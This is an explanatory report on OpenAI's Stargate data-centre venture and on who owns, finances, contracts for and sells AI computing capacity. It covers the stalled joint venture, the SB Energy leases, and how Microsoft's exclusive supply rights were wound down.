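# The Stargate joint venture and who controls AI computing capacity

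## What was announced, and how AI computing capacity is supplied

Stargate is a joint venture to build data centres in the United States for OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. OpenAI announced it on 21 January 2025 with the Japanese investment group SoftBank, the software and cloud company Oracle, and MGX, an investment firm in Abu Dhabi. The data centres would hold the specialised chips used to train and run AI models. The industry calls the capacity of these chips "compute". OpenAI rents nearly all the compute it uses, so a venture of this size raised the question of who would own the new compute, pay for it and decide how it was used.

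### The terms of the announcement

*Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), a short statement by OpenAI and SoftBank, describes a new company that "intends to invest $500 billion over the next four years" in AI infrastructure for OpenAI and would begin deploying $100 billion "immediately". SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX were the first equity funders, providing money in exchange for shares. SoftBank took financial responsibility and OpenAI operational responsibility. Masayoshi Son, SoftBank's chief executive, became chairman. The statement also lists Oracle and OpenAI as "key initial technology partners", along with three companies that were not among the first funders: Microsoft and the chip designers Nvidia and Arm (a SoftBank company).

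Much was still undecided when the venture was announced. At the White House event that day, Son spoke of starting with $100 billion and called the $500 billion a goal, according to *SoftBank CEO Masayoshi Son will lead massive $500 billion Stargate project* (Gerut, 2025). The partners had yet to finalise "definitive agreements", and ten days later OpenAI was inviting proposals for land and power. OpenAI and SoftBank did not say how large any funder's share was or whether the new company would own buildings, chips or both.

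Construction had begun before the venture existed. According to the statement, the buildout was starting in Texas, and Oracle's Larry Ellison told the White House audience that ten data centres were already under construction there. DCD's *OpenAI announces The Stargate Project* identified the site as probably Oracle's project in Abilene, on a campus that Oracle leased from the developer Crusoe. The research organisation Epoch AI tracks the site by satellite, and its *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates the first land clearing to the end of May 2024, almost eight months before the announcement.

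Before the announcement, OpenAI depended on Microsoft, its partner since 2019 and, as GeekWire reported, the exclusive provider of its new cloud capacity. Even at Abilene, Oracle was to lease the site and sublease it to Microsoft for OpenAI's use, according to Raffetto (2025), in *Crusoe Begins Second Phase of Abilene Data Center, Adding Six Buildings*. On the day of the announcement, Microsoft (2025) disclosed that it had exchanged its exclusivity for a right of first refusal, which gives it the first chance to supply OpenAI on the terms a rival offers.

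### The layers of a data centre

Several firms can each hold a different part of one data centre. The Abilene site is a good example because reporters traced most of the contracts behind it.

The role of Lancium, a developer of land and power, is limited to finding the site and providing the electrical infrastructure, as Robb (2025) explained in *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory*. Crusoe constructs the buildings and owns them with the asset manager Blue Owl and an investment fund, Primary Digital Infrastructure. Siegler, in *The Stargate Data Center Layer Cake*, compiled the financing details from 2025 reports in the Financial Times and The Information. Crusoe and Blue Owl raised $15 billion in debt and equity, of which JPMorgan lent $9.6 billion. Oracle agreed to lease the site for 15 years and to spend about $40 billion on some 400,000 Nvidia chips for it. OpenAI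 rents the computing power from Oracle.

Most large sites have the same layers, though the firms in each layer vary. Among cloud companies, the hyperscalers are the largest data-centre operators: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies, such as CoreWeave, that mainly rent out AI chips.

| Layer | Kind of firm that typically holds it | At Abilene |
|---|---|---|
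| Land and power | Land or energy developer | Lancium |
| Building, with cooling and electrical equipment | Data-centre developer, with investment funds and banks behind it | Crusoe, Blue Owl, Primary Digital Infrastructure |
| Chips, servers and network | Hyperscaler or neocloud | Oracle |
| Cloud operation (running the chips and making them available to customers) | Usually the owner of the chips | Oracle |
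| Contract for use | AI developer, or a cloud company that rents the capacity on | OpenAI |
| User | AI developer | OpenAI |

The last two rows are separate layers, although OpenAI fills both at Abilene. Under the earlier plan, Microsoft would have held the contract with Oracle and OpenAI would have used the chips. Such arrangements are still common. Microsoft, for example, rents compute from neoclouds and then rents it out to its own customers, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip ownership.

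The Stargate joint venture is not in the table. As of the 2025 reports that Siegler quotes, it had not invested in Abilene, although the site was already called the first Stargate project. Below, "Stargate joint venture" therefore means the company announced in January 2025, and "Stargate sites" means the data centres that OpenAI and its partners call Stargate, whoever owns them.

A more recent project divides the layers differently. In August 2026 OpenAI signed a 20-year lease on a campus in Pike County, Ohio. SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary, will build, own and operate the data centre, and OpenAI will be its direct customer, with no cloud company named as an intermediary. OpenAI (2026) said the site will host only Nvidia hardware but did not name the owner of the chips.

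### Four questions about control

Control over compute is the power to decide who uses it, which can come from owning, contracting for, financing or operating it. It helps to ask separately who owns the chips, who has a contractual claim on them, who bears the financial risk, and who sells the resulting services to customers.

The owner chooses the tenant, as Oracle did at Abilene, where it had been dealing with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, before OpenAI became the customer. By Siegler's account, xAI left because Musk found construction too slow. Once a tenant has signed, it decides what the chips do until the contract ends. Ownership statistics don't show this control. Epoch AI credits rented compute to the cloud company that provides it, so its figures show OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic owning little, even though each directs a great deal of computing.

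A contractual claim to capacity usually comes with a duty to pay. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* describes multi-year "take-or-pay" contracts, under which the customer pays for an agreed amount of capacity even if it doesn't use it. CoreWeave then borrows against its equipment, using those contracts to support the debt. A customer's commitment can therefore finance chips that the customer never owns, and it exposes the lenders to the risk that the customer cannot pay.

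Financial risk falls on whoever loses money if the demand doesn't arrive or the customer can't pay, and that can be a firm with no claim on the compute. In Ohio, Nvidia has reportedly agreed to cover SB Energy's losses if OpenAI drops the lease and no other tenant appears, up to $105 billion if SB Energy has to sell the site. The figure comes from the Wall Street Journal, as cited in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026). A developer may be unable to borrow without such a guarantee, so the guarantor has some influence over which sites get built.

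Selling the result means selling access to the models that run on the chips. The seller deals with the customers, whose payments ultimately have to cover the rent, the chips and the loans.

Under the 2025 terms, these questions have four different answers at Abilene. Oracle owns the chips, OpenAI has the claim on them, JPMorgan has $9.6 billion of loans at risk in the buildings, and Microsoft sells the result. Microsoft kept its exclusive right to host OpenAI's API, which other companies use to build on OpenAI's models, and also offered the models through its own Azure cloud service. These roles overlap, since Oracle also carries risk through its lease and chip purchases, and OpenAI also sells directly to customers. But a firm can have a large role in one and almost none in another, so the question of who controls Abilene has no single answer.

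### Gigawatts, H100-equivalents and dollars

Companies usually describe a data centre's size by the electrical power it can draw, measured in gigawatts. One gigawatt is a billion watts, enough for around a million US homes according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Power is a convenient measure because developers have to secure it early and outsiders can work it out from permits and cooling equipment.

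Press reports often mix two measures of a data center's power. IT power is what the servers and network equipment can draw, and facility power adds cooling, lighting and electrical losses. Epoch AI estimates that each of Abilene's eight buildings has 103 megawatts of IT power and 147 megawatts of facility power. The second figure comes from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which compares six estimates ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts. The eight buildings together have 824 megawatts of IT power and about 1,180 megawatts of facility power, so reports of a 0.8-gigawatt Abilene and a 1.2-gigawatt Abilene can both be right. Similarly, Deutscher's headline calls the Ohio site a 10-gigawatt campus, but that figure is for the new energy infrastructure that will support it. OpenAI contracted for about 8 gigawatts of IT power there.

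A gigawatt also tells us little about how much computing a site can do, because newer chips do more with the same electricity. The H100-equivalent corrects for this. It takes the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, as the unit:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × peak 8-bit operations per second of each chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

Epoch AI converts chips to H100-equivalents by dividing their combined peak computing rate by that of one H100. It uses the rates for 8-bit arithmetic because, to the best of its knowledge, most training runs for leading models use it. Abilene's first building holds roughly 50,000 newer Nvidia chips, equivalent to 127,000 H100s, or about two and a half per chip. The whole campus is equivalent to about 1.02 million H100s.

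Next door, Microsoft is building on land originally planned as an extension of the campus. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* projects 1.48 million H100-equivalents there by late 2027, using 672 megawatts of IT power. That is nearly 80% more computing per gigawatt than at the original site. A company's share of the world's AI gigawatts can therefore differ substantially from its share of the computing. The H100-equivalent is also an imperfect measure, since it counts peak arithmetic and leaves out memory, the speed of the links between chips, and idle time.

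Dollars are the least precise of the three measures. The $500 billion announced in January 2025 could buy amounts of compute that differ by a factor of almost two, depending on which cost figures are used. Epoch AI assumes $38 billion of capital per gigawatt of IT power ($26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for construction), which gives $31.2 billion for Abilene. The 2025 press reports give a total of $55 billion, with $15 billion for the buildings and $40 billion for the chips. Epoch AI applies a flat rate to every site and warns that real costs vary with the price each buyer negotiates, among other things. At its rate, $500 billion would pay for sixteen campuses like Abilene, with about 13 gigawatts of IT power, compared with nine campuses and about 7.5 gigawatts at the cost in the press reports.

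### Announced, contracted and operating capacity

Announced capacity is what a company has said it will build or use, contracted capacity is covered by a signed agreement, and operating capacity is already running. News coverage tends to add the three together, although they can be years apart.

None of the Abilene campus was operating on 21 January 2025. Epoch AI dates the opening of the first building to late September 2025 and the second to December. Two more followed around May 2026. Oracle told investors on 10 September 2026 that it had delivered six of the eight buildings to the customer. Epoch AI estimates the start of November for the last two, extrapolating from how long an earlier building took, but Oracle had given no date. According to the 2025 reports, the full campus was expected by mid-2026, so it was some months late even though work was well under way when Stargate was announced.

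OpenAI's lease entitles it to future computing capacity at the Ohio site, which is far from operating. OpenAI expects the first 800 megawatts in 2028 and construction to continue through 2032, all subject to permits, environmental reviews and financing. It will start paying only as finished capacity becomes available.

The gap can be just as wide for a whole company. At the end of 2025, CoreWeave had over 850 megawatts of "active power" and about 3.1 gigawatts contracted, so it was using a little over a quarter of its contracted power. By the middle of 2026 the figures were 1.5 and 3.7 gigawatts, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Reports $2.58 Billion Q2 2026 Revenue Amid Infrastructure Expansion*. "Contracted" refers to power that CoreWeave has secured for its own data centres. Its customers' purchase commitments appear separately as backlog, which is contracted revenue for services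 a supplier has not yet delivered.

Epoch AI bases most of its chip ownership figures on when a chip maker books a sale. Installation can take weeks or months after delivery, so a chip may be counted as Oracle's or Microsoft's before it is in use.

Announced capacity can also go to a company other than the one it was planned for. The land next to Abilene that Microsoft is building on was originally meant for an expansion for OpenAI and Oracle. Nvidia and Meta reportedly took an interest in it before Microsoft acquired it. Microsoft will own the chips there and probably use them itself.

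## What became of the joint venture

As far as outsiders can tell, the company announced in January 2025 has never built or owned a data centre. OpenAI instead signed very large contracts with its partners one at a time, and it now uses the name Stargate for all of these contracts.

### From announcement to standstill

Oracle's calls with investors show how slowly Stargate took shape as a company. In early 2025 Larry Ellison said that Oracle had yet to sign any Stargate contract but expected a large one "fairly soon", according to Data Center Dynamics' *Oracle yet to sign Stargate contract*. In June Safra Catz, then Oracle's chief executive, told analysts that the venture "is still in formation", as CRN's *Oracle Q4 Earnings* quotes her. Asianet Newsable also reported her remark that Oracle's business with OpenAI was nonetheless "part of our future very much so". Oracle was already treating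 OpenAI as a customer separately from the venture. Ellison said on the same call that if Stargate turned out as advertised, Oracle's forecast for contracted revenue was too low.

A month later the Wall Street Journal reported that the "newly formed company" had not completed a single data-centre deal. OODA Loop's *SoftBank and OpenAI’s $500 Billion AI Project Struggles to Get Off Ground* reproduces the opening of that story. The partners had promised to deploy $100 billion "immediately", but now planned only one small data centre by the end of the year, probably in Ohio. OpenAI and SoftBank responded in a joint statement that they were advancing projects in several states. It is still unclear whether or when the partners finished legally forming the company.

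In February 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported that the joint venture had hired no staff and was not developing any data centres. It cited three people involved in what it called a "shelved idea", according to The Decoder's *Stargate's $500 billion AI infrastructure project reportedly stalls over unresolved disputes*. OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank declined to comment. Two months later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had "in practice" abandoned the venture, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI has effectively abandoned first-party Stargate data centers*. By December 2026 there was no public sign that this had changed. OpenAI's largest data-centre deal since then, the Ohio lease of August 2026, is with a SoftBank subsidiary, not the joint venture.

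### What the partners disagreed about

Longport's *A year after the White House press conference* reports that the partners began arguing within weeks of the announcement about who would lead and how to divide the work. The underlying dispute was over property. SoftBank controls SB Energy, a developer with its own land and power projects. Data Centre Review's *OpenAI/Softbank 'Stargate' project stalls, pivots to single Ohio data centre* (2025), citing the Journal's story, reports that the partners could not agree how many data centres to put on sites tied to SB Energy. Using those sites would have made SoftBank the landlord of a company it was also funding. SoftBank had committed $30 billion to OpenAI that year, and it took on debt and sold assets to raise the money.

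OpenAI wanted to own the sites and decide what went into them. Tom's Hardware's *Stargate AI data centers for OpenAI reportedly delayed by squabbles between partners* lists control of the systems as a second point of dispute. The founding statement had given SoftBank "financial responsibility" and OpenAI "operational responsibility", but this left both questions unsettled, because a firm that finances a building usually expects to own it, and a firm that operates one usually expects to choose the equipment. The partners also disagreed about the financial responsibility itself, according to Chen's DIGITIMES summary of The Information's report.

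### OpenAI's attempt to own data centres

While these talks dragged on, OpenAI tried to build on its own. It reasoned that renting from cloud companies could cost more in the long run and would leave it dependent on them. Employees travelled the country looking for sites that could support campuses of 800 megawatts to 1.2 gigawatts, with much of the power available in 2026 and 2027. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI couldn’t finance its data centers*, executives at this stage considered using Stargate as a separate company that would build data centres and lease them back to OpenAI, or as a purely financial vehicle for raising money to buy chips and infrastructure.

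Neither happened, because OpenAI was a poor credit risk. It had heavy losses and no proven way of making a profit, and a data centre requires billions of dollars of borrowing years before it earns anything. Summaries of The Information's reporting differ on how firmly lenders refused. The Decoder writes that they were unwilling to back the projects, while Tom's Hardware writes that OpenAI would have paid a significant premium and that lenders offered much better terms when a more creditworthy tenant, such as Oracle, signed the lease. The second account explains more of what followed, since OpenAI ended up using much the same kind of data centre, backed by another company's credit.

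OpenAI presents the change as a choice. Its finance chief, Sarah Friar, said at Davos in January 2026 that the company deliberately worked with partners to protect its balance sheet. Her explanation is compatible with the lenders' account, since a company that can borrow only at a premium has good reason to let others borrow instead.

The same weakness showed up abroad. OpenAI paused Stargate UK in April 2026, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) quotes the company as saying it would proceed when regulation and energy prices allowed. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, told the Financial Times that only "the financing environment for OpenAI" had changed. Microsoft took over a planned 230-megawatt Stargate site in Narvik, Norway, that same month. OpenAI is to rent the capacity from Microsoft instead of directly from the developer, Nscale. One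 of the Financial Times's sources preferred Microsoft to OpenAI as a tenant because it was "more creditworthy".

### Contracts with one partner at a time

Oracle was first, agreeing in July 2025 to develop 4.5 gigawatts of capacity for OpenAI across several US sites under a contract that did not involve SoftBank.

The agreement with SoftBank took longer and depended on resolving a dispute over one site, in Milam County, Texas. OpenAI had hoped to build its first data centre of its own there, while SoftBank wanted to develop and own the site. OpenAI's team made several trips to Japan in September and October 2025 to negotiate with Masayoshi Son. Under the compromise, announced on 9 January 2026, SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy builds and operates the campus, while OpenAI designs it and holds a long lease. OpenAI and SoftBank also each invested $500 million in SB Energy, according to OpenAI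 (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), which advised SoftBank, describes the wider partnership as "non-exclusive", so either side can work with others.

OpenAI's design rights give it substantial control. They reportedly cover the cooling, power equipment, rack layout and cluster architecture (how many chips work together and how they are linked). OpenAI therefore decides what sort of computer the building holds, although it owns neither the building nor the land.

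In a working joint venture, the shareholders would have had to agree on each site and share its costs. Separate contracts let OpenAI negotiate different terms for each site, and a dispute with one partner need not delay construction by another. However, OpenAI owns none of the sites and must negotiate again whenever it wants more capacity. It has also signed with many companies outside the original partnership, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and the chip companies AMD and Cerebras.

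### Two meanings of "Stargate"

OpenAI disputes that Stargate failed. When it announced five new sites with Oracle and SoftBank in September 2025, it called Stargate its "overarching AI infrastructure platform" and included in it projects with CoreWeave, which was never a partner in the joint venture (OpenAI, 2025). *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (OpenAI, 2026), published in April, uses the name Stargate for the company's whole long-term effort to obtain compute. In that post, OpenAI concedes that "financing models and partnership structures may evolve" and argues that what matters is capacity arriving on time and at scale.

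Others have described the change less kindly. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) calls Stargate a "catchall brand". Anissa Gardizy, who covers data centres for The Information, wrote that people, even inside OpenAI, had a running joke that Stargate was more a "vibe" than a master plan.

OpenAI has a point about capacity, because a company that needs chips is no worse off if two parties sign the contract instead of four. But the answer about control depends on what Stargate means. If it is the joint venture, it controls no compute, and Son is chairman of a company with no operations. If it is OpenAI's compute programme, it covers contractual claims on a great deal of capacity, but those claims belong to OpenAI alone, and the ownership and most of the debt belong to whichever firm backs each site. The January 2025 announcement seemed to promise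 a single Stargate organisation that would own the data centres and decide who uses them, but no such organisation exists under either meaning.

### The sites and the 10-gigawatt goal

The table lists the main US sites OpenAI has announced with Oracle or SoftBank. It includes the Pike County site because a SoftBank company is building it for OpenAI, although OpenAI's announcement of the lease does not use the Stargate name.

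| Place | Builder | Chip owner | Planned power | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Crusoe, for Oracle | Oracle | 1.2 GW | Partly operating; six of eight buildings delivered by September 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Oracle | Presumably Oracle | Part of the 5.5 GW planned with Oracle | Contracted |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | Oracle | Presumably Oracle | Part of the same 5.5 GW | Contracted |
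| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Oracle and Vantage | Presumably Oracle | Part of the same 5.5 GW | Contracted |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Related Digital, for Oracle | Presumably Oracle | More than 1 GW, part of the 4.5 GW agreed with Oracle in July 2025 | Announced in October 2025 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank | Not named | Up to 1.5 GW together with Milam County | Ground broken by September 2025 |
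| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy | Not named | 1.2 GW | Ground broken in October 2025; leased to OpenAI |
| Pike County, Ohio | SB Energy | Not named; Nvidia hardware only | About 8 GW of IT power | Leased in August 2026; first 800 MW expected in 2028 |

The 5.5 gigawatts also included a possible 600-megawatt extension at Abilene. OpenAI and Oracle later scaled back their expansion there because of financing difficulties and revised demand forecasts, according to ServerNews' *Stargate* (2026). Abilene is the most advanced site. OpenAI says it trained its GPT-5.5 model there, and Oracle described the campus as nearly complete in November 2026, according to Faisal's *Oracle Says Its OpenAI Infrastructure Deal Is Fully Funded* (2026).

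OpenAI measures its progress against a goal of 10 gigawatts, but the goal has changed. In the founding statement, the goal was for a new company to invest $500 billion. By July 2025 OpenAI described it as $500 billion "into 10 gigawatts of AI infrastructure", in a passage the American Public Power Association quoted. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that month that the Oracle deal would take the company past the $500 billion, according to Axios' *OpenAI's data center ambitions collide with reality* (2025). In April 2026 OpenAI stated the goal as "securing" 10 gigawatts in the United States by 2029, which allows it to count a contract with any supplier, no matter who invests.

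In September 2025 OpenAI put planned capacity at nearly 7 gigawatts and expected to secure the full 10 gigawatts by the end of the year. The 7-gigawatt figure is rough, because OpenAI said it included Abilene's existing buildings and CoreWeave, but the Oracle and SoftBank sites announced that month add up to that much on their own. The Information reported that OpenAI missed its year-end target of 10 gigawatts from SoftBank and Oracle.

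On 29 April 2026 OpenAI announced that it had passed 10 gigawatts, with more than 3 of them added in the previous 90 days. According to Bloomberg, these are signed contracts. OpenAI did not list the contracts, so it isn't possible to check how much of the capacity comes from the original partners. The later Ohio lease would bring the contracted total to roughly 18 gigawatts, if the earlier contracts all stand and OpenAI measured their capacity in the same way. Most of that capacity does not exist yet. The six buildings delivered at Abilene together have about 0.6 gigawatts of IT power.

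### SoftBank as landlord

SoftBank now takes part in Stargate mainly through SB Energy, which began as a developer of solar power and battery storage, according to Energy Connects' *SoftBank-Backed Firm to File for IPO on Data Center Ambition* (2026). SB Energy applied to list its shares in September 2026, and its filing shows more clearly than anything so far what each side gets from these deals.

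OpenAI pays nothing in Ohio until finished capacity is ready, so the risk of delay during construction falls largely on SB Energy and its financiers. In return, OpenAI accepts a campus that will hold only Nvidia hardware, which rules out AMD's chips and the chips OpenAI is designing with Broadcom. Its control over equipment therefore looks narrower in Ohio than in Milam County.

SB Energy gets the buildings and two decades of rent, which it can borrow against. The Wall Street Journal obtained a draft of its prospectus, and *软银旗下数据中心SB Energy为锁定OpenAI租户，授予估值55亿美元认股权证*, by 李, summarises the newspaper's findings in Chinese. SB Energy planned to report more than $400 billion of data-centre backlog, although it had no data centres operating and only about 800 megawatts under construction. It earned about $140 million in revenue in the first half of 2026, mostly from renewable energy. Nearly all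 of its contracted capacity is in Ohio, where OpenAI had signed 17 leases and construction had not begun. In the draft, SB Energy warns investors of a "material dependence" on OpenAI.

SB Energy also gave OpenAI warrants, which are rights to buy shares on set terms, as part of a package for becoming the anchor tenant in Milam County. The warrants were worth $3.6 billion when issued in January 2026 and $5.5 billion by the end of June, according to W.Media's *SoftBank’s AI infrastructure firm SB Energy files to go public on Nasdaq*. SB Energy will account for them as a discount on OpenAI's rent. OpenAI can expect only a single-digit percentage of the shares after the listing, so it benefits if SB Energy does well but can't control the company. SoftBank keeps control of SB Energy and is also a large investor in OpenAI, so it has a stake in both the landlord and the tenant.

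Even so, SoftBank's backing was not enough to finance the Ohio site. SB Energy says its ability to raise the money depends heavily on Nvidia's guarantee of up to $105 billion. According to Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model*, the guarantee covers land, power and buildings for the first 4.25 gigawatts and applies if OpenAI fails to pay or becomes insolvent and defaults. Nvidia would then pay the difference between a guaranteed minimum value and whatever a new lease or a sale brings in. For example, if the guaranteed value were $10 billion and a new tenant brought in $7 billion, Nvidia would pay $3 billion, and OpenAI would owe Nvidia that amount.

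If OpenAI defaulted, Nvidia could also take over the lease or help find another tenant. OpenAI's chip supplier could therefore have a say in who uses one of the world's largest data centres. According to SiliconANGLE, Nvidia has an option to guarantee a further 3.78 gigawatts, and OpenAI must find another guarantor if Nvidia declines.

Several things could still stop or shrink the project. The federal timetable puts key environmental reviews in late December 2026, and in July Ohio's environmental regulator found an application for a water-quality certificate incomplete. The developer of the first gas plant, of about 2 gigawatts, plans to start construction in early 2027. Nelson's *OpenAI Signs 20-Year Lease at Nvidia-Backed Data Center Development* cites a New York Times report that the campus could cost $500 billion, as much as the partners announced for all of Stargate. But at Epoch AI's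 flat rate of $38 billion per gigawatt, it would cost about $304 billion. SB Energy hoped to raise $5 billion to $7 billion from its listing, a small part of either sum. By October it was considering delaying the listing until December or the following year, according to The Information's *SB Energy Considers Waiting Until December or Later for an IPO*.

### MGX

MGX, the fourth original funder, has had little visible part in these projects. OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced the September 2025 sites without it, and it has no announced role in the Milam County or Pike County leases. SB Energy's prospectus lists SoftBank, OpenAI and Nvidia as strategic investors, according to Renaissance Capital. MGX may have made investments that the partners have not disclosed, but a shareholding in a dormant company would give it no say over the sites OpenAI now uses.

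## How Microsoft's exclusive right to supply OpenAI was removed

OpenAI could sign its contract with Oracle only because Microsoft had agreed to let other companies supply it. Microsoft gave up its exclusive rights through three agreements between January 2025 and April 2026. It gained something each time. The most visible gain was OpenAI's promise to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

### Four versions of the agreement

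Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI has published their contracts. Public information about them comes mostly from the companies' announcements and from two regulators that read confidential documents. Staff at the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) examined three partnerships of this kind for *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025). Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated whether Microsoft had come to control OpenAI. Its *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) is the most detailed public account of the terms up to January 2025, although the CMA deleted many passages at the companies' request.

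Some of the terms depended on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Quartz (2026) describes as an AI system that rivals or exceeds human intelligence. The table gives the original agreement as last revised in 2023.

| Agreement | Compute | Sale of the models | Intellectual property | Revenue share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019, revised in 2021 and 2023 | Microsoft is the exclusive supplier | OpenAI must host all its models and services on Azure | Microsoft has an exclusive licence, which leaves out AGI | Each company pays the other a share |
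| January 2025 | Microsoft has a right of first refusal on new capacity and lets OpenAI build more, mainly for research and training | The API stays exclusive to Azure | Microsoft keeps its licence; the contract runs to 2030 | Each company pays the other a share |
| October 2025 | Microsoft gives up the right of first refusal; OpenAI commits to another $250 billion of Azure services | The API stays exclusive to Azure until AGI, except for US national security customers | The licence to models and products runs to 2032 and is exclusive until AGI | Continues until an expert panel verifies AGI |
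| April 2026 | Microsoft is the "primary cloud partner", without exclusivity | OpenAI can sell every product through any cloud, but normally releases it on Azure first | The licence runs to 2032 and is no longer exclusive | OpenAI pays until 2030, up to a cap; Microsoft pays nothing |

The partnership began when Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its "exclusive cloud provider" (OpenAI, 2019). The companies said publicly that Microsoft would be OpenAI's "preferred partner" for commercialising its work (Los Angeles Times, *Microsoft to invest $1 billion in OpenAI*, 2019), but the CMA found that their contract made Microsoft solely responsible for commercialising new technologies that came out of the partnership. In 2021, OpenAI gained some right to sell these technologies itself.

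OpenAI got dedicated machines in return. In 2020 Microsoft announced a supercomputer it had built exclusively for OpenAI, and the 2023 agreement required Microsoft to deliver a series of supercomputers and OpenAI to buy them. Microsoft was also the exclusive provider of OpenAI's other cloud computing. The arrangement suited both companies as long as Microsoft could build as fast as OpenAI's needs grew.

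### Compute, the API and the licence

News reports often refer to Microsoft's "exclusivity" as if it were one right, but Microsoft held three, and they did not all end together.

Under Microsoft's exclusivity, OpenAI could run its work only on computing capacity that came through Microsoft. This exclusivity ended for new capacity on 21 January 2025, but Microsoft kept a right of first refusal, which gave it priority over other suppliers, until 28 October 2025.

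Microsoft's exclusivity over the API meant that requests from other companies' software to OpenAI's models had to run on Azure. This exclusivity narrowed in October 2025, when OpenAI gained permission to serve US national security customers from any cloud. It ended on 27 April 2026, fifteen months after the exclusivity over compute.

The exclusive licence let Microsoft build OpenAI's models into its own products, such as its Copilot assistants. OpenAI kept the same rights but could not license the models to another company. This exclusivity also ended on 27 April 2026. Microsoft still has a licence to use the models, but it can no longer stop OpenAI from licensing them to Microsoft's competitors. Continued access would matter if OpenAI ran into trouble. In a remark quoted by FTC staff, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, once said that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights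 to continue the innovation".

Under the January 2025 terms, OpenAI could obtain compute from other suppliers but could not use it for API work, according to the CMA. OpenAI could therefore train a model on chips in an Oracle data centre, but could not use them to handle requests from businesses using the API. It still needed Azure for every API customer it gained, so a rule that appeared to be about sales also preserved part of Microsoft's control over OpenAI's compute.

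The CMA concluded that, before these changes, exclusivity had allowed Microsoft to use its control of compute to put significant pressure on OpenAI. It also said the exclusivity affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds. The regulator nonetheless decided that Microsoft had "a high degree of material influence" but did not control OpenAI's commercial policy, and it gave particular weight to the new compute terms in reaching that view.

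### How a right of first refusal works

Under a typical right of first refusal, OpenAI would negotiate the price, size and delivery date of a new data centre with one of Microsoft's rivals, then show the agreed terms to Microsoft. Microsoft could take the contract on those terms. If it declined, OpenAI would sign with the rival.

Microsoft's right of first refusal can discourage rivals from offering OpenAI capacity, even though OpenAI would get the same terms from either supplier. In *Rethinking Rights of First Refusal* (1999), the legal scholar David Walker argued that such rights deter outside bidders, who may spend money on an offer only for the holder to take the deal. A serious offer to supply a data centre is expensive to prepare, because the bidder needs land, a power supply, quotes for chips and talks with lenders.

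An invented example shows how much depends on how often Microsoft uses its right. Suppose that a rival would earn $2 billion from a contract, before counting the $1.5 billion it must spend to prepare a bid. (The preparation cost is unrealistically high, to keep the numbers simple.) If Microsoft matches half of all bids, the rival can expect to earn 0.5 × 2 = $1 billion. That is less than the cost of bidding, so the rival stays out. If Microsoft is short of capacity and matches only one bid in ten, the rival can expect 0.9 × 2 = $1.8 billion, and it bids. More generally, the rival bids if

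(1 − chance that Microsoft matches) × earnings from the contract > cost of preparing the bid

With these numbers, bidding pays only if Microsoft matches less than a quarter of the time.

The right also lets Microsoft see the rival's price before choosing its own. In an ordinary competition for a contract, each supplier has to guess what the others will charge, and the fear of losing pushes it to offer a lower price. Microsoft can instead wait for an offer and match it if the contract still looks profitable. Sushil Bikhchandani, Steven Lippman and Ryan Reade modelled this in *On the Right-of-First-Refusal* (2005) and found that the right benefits its holder at the expense of the seller and the other bidders. They studied a seller that grants the right to one of its buyers, whereas OpenAI is a buyer and the bidders are suppliers, but the same reasoning applies.

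A rival has more reason to worry if Microsoft can judge the contract better than it can, which is plausible after years of supplying OpenAI. Suppose half of the contracts earn $4 billion and half earn nothing, so the average is still $2 billion. If Microsoft can tell them apart and matches every bid on a good contract, the rival wins only the worthless ones, and its expected earnings fall from $1 billion to zero. Economists call this the winner's curse, because the bidder tends to win when it would have been better off losing. A shortage at Microsoft largely removes the problem, because Microsoft then has to turn down good contracts too. If it can match only one bid in ten, always on a good contract, the rival can expect to earn $1.6 billion, which still just covers the cost of bidding.

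So the same clause can shut rivals out or barely affect them, depending on how much spare capacity its holder has. The events of 2025 fit a holder with little spare capacity. The right was in force when Oracle signed its 4.5-gigawatt contract, and Google also began supplying OpenAI that summer, according to *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026). The right did not stop large contracts, but it may have deterred smaller suppliers, whose decisions not to bid would leave no public record.

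It is also unclear how closely the actual clause followed the usual form. The CMA said OpenAI could go elsewhere for "any shortfall", but redacted what had to happen first. OpenAI may have had to bring Microsoft a finished offer from a rival, as in the example, or it may only have had to tell Microsoft how much it needed and wait for an answer. In the second case, rivals could wait until Microsoft had declined before bidding, and so would risk much less.

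OpenAI had good reason to accept even a restrictive version because it was starting from full exclusivity. Microsoft's rivals could not supply OpenAI directly under that arrangement, however good their offers.

### Whether Stargate caused the change

Microsoft disclosed the new terms on the day the partners announced Stargate. GeekWire wrote that the terms cleared the way for OpenAI to work with Oracle and others on the venture. The earlier record supports that reading and suggests that the underlying cause was OpenAI's need for more compute than Microsoft was supplying, although the timing made it look as if Stargate had forced the change.

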